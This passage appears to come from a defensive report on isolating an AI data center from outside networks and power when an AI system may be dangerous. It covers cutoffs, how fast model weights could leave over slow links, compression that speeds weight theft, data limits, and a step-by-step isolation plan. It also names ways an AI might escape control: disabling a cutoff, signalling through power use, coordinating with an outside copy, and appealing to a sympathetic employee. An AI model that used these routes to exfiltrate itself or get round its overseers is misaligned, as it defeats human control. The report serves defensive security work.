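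In the usual power setup Pilz and Heim describe, batteries take over when the grid fails, diesel generators start if the failure lasts more than a couple of minutes, and a central distributor sends the power to the racks, cooling and other equipment. A remote cutoff has to be placed after the point where backup power joins, preferably on the circuits that feed only the servers. The production network should have no control over the cutoff, or the AI system might be able to disable it.

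The owner should also warn the utility, though one site is unlikely to endanger a large grid. A site with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs would need about 128 megawatts at the server power rating that Pilz and Heim give. Newer chips need more, but the grid operator PJM lost about thirty times that much in July and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

Very little information can leave over a power-only path. A program could perhaps signal by varying the servers' electricity use, which an outside meter could record, but only slowly and only to someone watching for it.

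A false alarm is the more likely failure. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button for fires, and TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* reports that accidental presses have historically been a major cause of outages, usually because someone mistook the button for a door release. A remote version of the button adds the risk that an attacker triggers it. Requiring two people to send the command would reduce both risks but would somewhat delay the shutdown in a real emergency.

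Those buttons also turn off more than the servers. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* describes US electrical rules that require a system to cut power to both the computing equipment and its dedicated cooling in rooms that use certain flexible wiring methods, with an exception for some critical systems. Pressing the button may therefore shut down the storage, the management switches and the cooling at once.

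Besides destroying evidence in the servers' memory, sudden power loss has other costs even when it works as planned:

- **Work in progress.** If a training job saves its state every half hour, an abrupt cut wastes up to 50,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.
- **The management software.** Allen and colleagues note that job schedulers and login directories may hold information that has to survive a restart. An abrupt cut could damage it.
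- **Restart time.** Servers without their own disks can't start until staff have repaired any service nodes that the same cut damaged.

An owner can avoid much of this by wiring the service nodes, storage, management switches and cooling to separate breakers from the compute racks. A remote command could then cut power to the GPUs and leave the rest running. Evidence in the GPU servers' memory would still be lost, so power-only control works best as a last resort if another arrangement fails.

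### What a slow line can carry

Slow links look safer because they take longer to carry a large file. The most valuable file in an AI cluster is likely to be a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. The table assumes that a program is sending a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, with no other traffic on the line. In the last two columns, the program compresses the file first.

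| Link | 1 terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two edge links of 100 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Serial line at 115,200 bits per second | 2.75 years | 63 days | 10 days |

The serial figure allows for the two extra bits with which a serial port normally marks the beginning and end of each byte.

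Any useful limit on data rate has to be on the outside circuit, because the management network itself can be fast. The switch that NVIDIA specifies for management networks has 48 ports that run at 1 gigabit per second and four that run at 100. If all 48 sent at full speed, a terabyte would pass through the switch in less than three minutes.

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed models have to work immediately, but a thief can compress them much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters 16-fold and lost 1.6% accuracy on a standard test. The repair used about 0.01% as much data as the original training.

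The 100-fold figure is more speculative. It rests partly on signs that larger models compress better, which the researchers measured by comparing weights, not by testing a restored model. A file already stored in a compact format would also shrink less. Even so, 16-fold compression alone cuts the time needed to copy the weights out over the serial line from years to months.

A long transfer gives staff time to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If the daily chance is 1%, a thief on the serial line would almost never finish sending the uncompressed file, but would succeed 53% of the time after 16-fold compression and 90% after 100-fold compression, which shortens the transfer to about ten days. Staff at an isolated site should be watching the one remaining link closely.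 If they had a 10% chance of detection each day, the ten-day transfer would succeed about 35% of the time.

A better defense is to limit the total amount of data that leaves the data center, whatever the speed. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic uses limits on outgoing data as a defense. A 10-gigabyte limit could still be too high, because a terabyte compressed 100 times would fit within it. A limit of 1 gigabyte would leave a margin and still allow five days of the rack-level readings described above.

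None of this stops short messages. A serial line at 115,200 bits per second carries 11,520 characters a second, so a page of text takes about a quarter of a second and a one-megabyte program about a minute and a half. A command to turn off a server, a password, or a plea to a sympathetic employee takes a few hundred characters at most.

Even a few bits may be useful to someone who already has a similar AI system. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model attempt problems and then ask a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about each attempt. Of the problems that the small model had failed and the stronger model had solved, the small model could solve 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder tests once it had the ten answers.

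The experiment is weak evidence that ten bits can convey much knowledge, because the small model did almost as well on several of the tests when it answered its own questions, and the stronger model could see the correct solutions while answering. The general point is sounder, that two parties sharing a model only need to send what the model wouldn't have produced anyway. If a copy of the AI system were already running outside the site, the two copies could coordinate over almost any line.

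Slow links and data limits therefore protect the weights. To stop messages as well, the owner has to control who can use the link and which direction data can travel, or have no link.

### An order of steps for an isolation that keeps access

This order leaves no gap between ending remote workers' access and cutting the edge uplinks, unlike the official staged plan for utilities. Steps 1 and 2 should be done during ordinary working hours, long before an emergency.

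1. **Find every link.** The list should cover vendors' remote access, including what contractors and managed service companies use only in emergencies. Staff can check it by following each cable that leaves the building, looking for antennas and telephone sockets near console servers, and comparing the result with bills from carriers and mobile companies. A forgotten modem often still has a monthly charge. The makers of the generators, cooling and storage should confirm in writing how they connect.
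2. **Prepare the inside.** The site needs a workstation on the management network, local accounts, a clock, printed addresses and trusted copies of firmware and switch settings. A drill shows whether they work.
3. **Get people in place.** At least two people who can run the cluster enter the building, and they and the engineers outside confirm that they can talk over telephones that don't use the site's network.
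4. **Test the path that will remain.** An engineer logs in over it and reads the state of one server. Staff also turn off any feature that could undo the isolation, such as timed rollback or automatic switching to a cellular backup.
5. **Separate the management network from the cluster.** Staff disconnect the head nodes from it, or block them, and close the channels between hosts and their BMCs where they can. If this would take more than a few minutes, they go straight to step 6 and leave the management link unplugged until they have finished.
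6. **Cut the edge uplinks.** Staff unplug all of them together, along with links to the office network and other sites. Remote workers' VPN access ends at the same moment.
7. **Look for what is still connected.** People outside try to reach every known address at the site. They also ask each vendor whether its equipment there is still sending reports, which can reveal a link that the list missed. Staff inside unplug modems and antennas one at a time.
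8. **Narrow the remaining link.** It should carry only what the next task needs. If engineers are just watching, a diode or a filter that passes readings is enough.
9. **Save evidence, then stop what has to stop.** Staff copy what they can to storage inside the building before they turn servers off. If the AI system is doing harm in the meantime, they cut the power and accept the loss.
10. **Cut the last link when a trigger occurs.** Triggers could include an unexplained login, outgoing data above the limit, or a failed check on the link's filter. The people in the building should be able to do this without asking permission.

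If the danger is immediate, step 6 comes first and disconnects every outside link, including the management circuit. Engineers can restore a narrow path once they understand the danger. This order gives up remote access for a few hours, but keeping the circuit up would give the AI system those hours to find it.

### Pressure to widen the link

A skeptic could accept these limits and still object that people won't keep to them. During an emergency, someone will need a larger file, a faster connection or help from another vendor. Each request will be reasonable, but granting them will turn the narrow link into an ordinary one by the end of the week.

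This can happen in written guidance, without any emergency. Cisco's guide makes several exceptions to its own air-gap rule, each of which solves a real problem. Story and den Besten also had good reasons for their two extra connections.

A line that is too slow for a thief is also too slow for an investigator, which adds to the pressure. At 10 megabits per second, specialists would need nine days to copy a terabyte of memory from a suspect server, so they would presumably ask for a faster line almost immediately.

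This objection is serious for the carrier link and the cellular link, since an engineer can widen either by changing settings or calling the carrier. It has less force against a diode or a power-only cutoff, because somebody would have to install a new cable, and other people might notice. An owner can also make the first two somewhat harder to widen. The link could shut off every few hours unless two people renew it, and someone outside the investigation could decide on requests to widen it. Investigators who need large files could work on them at the site.

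These measures only slow the process. An owner who doubts that the company would follow them for a week or more should plan for the first arrangement and pay for the staff it needs.
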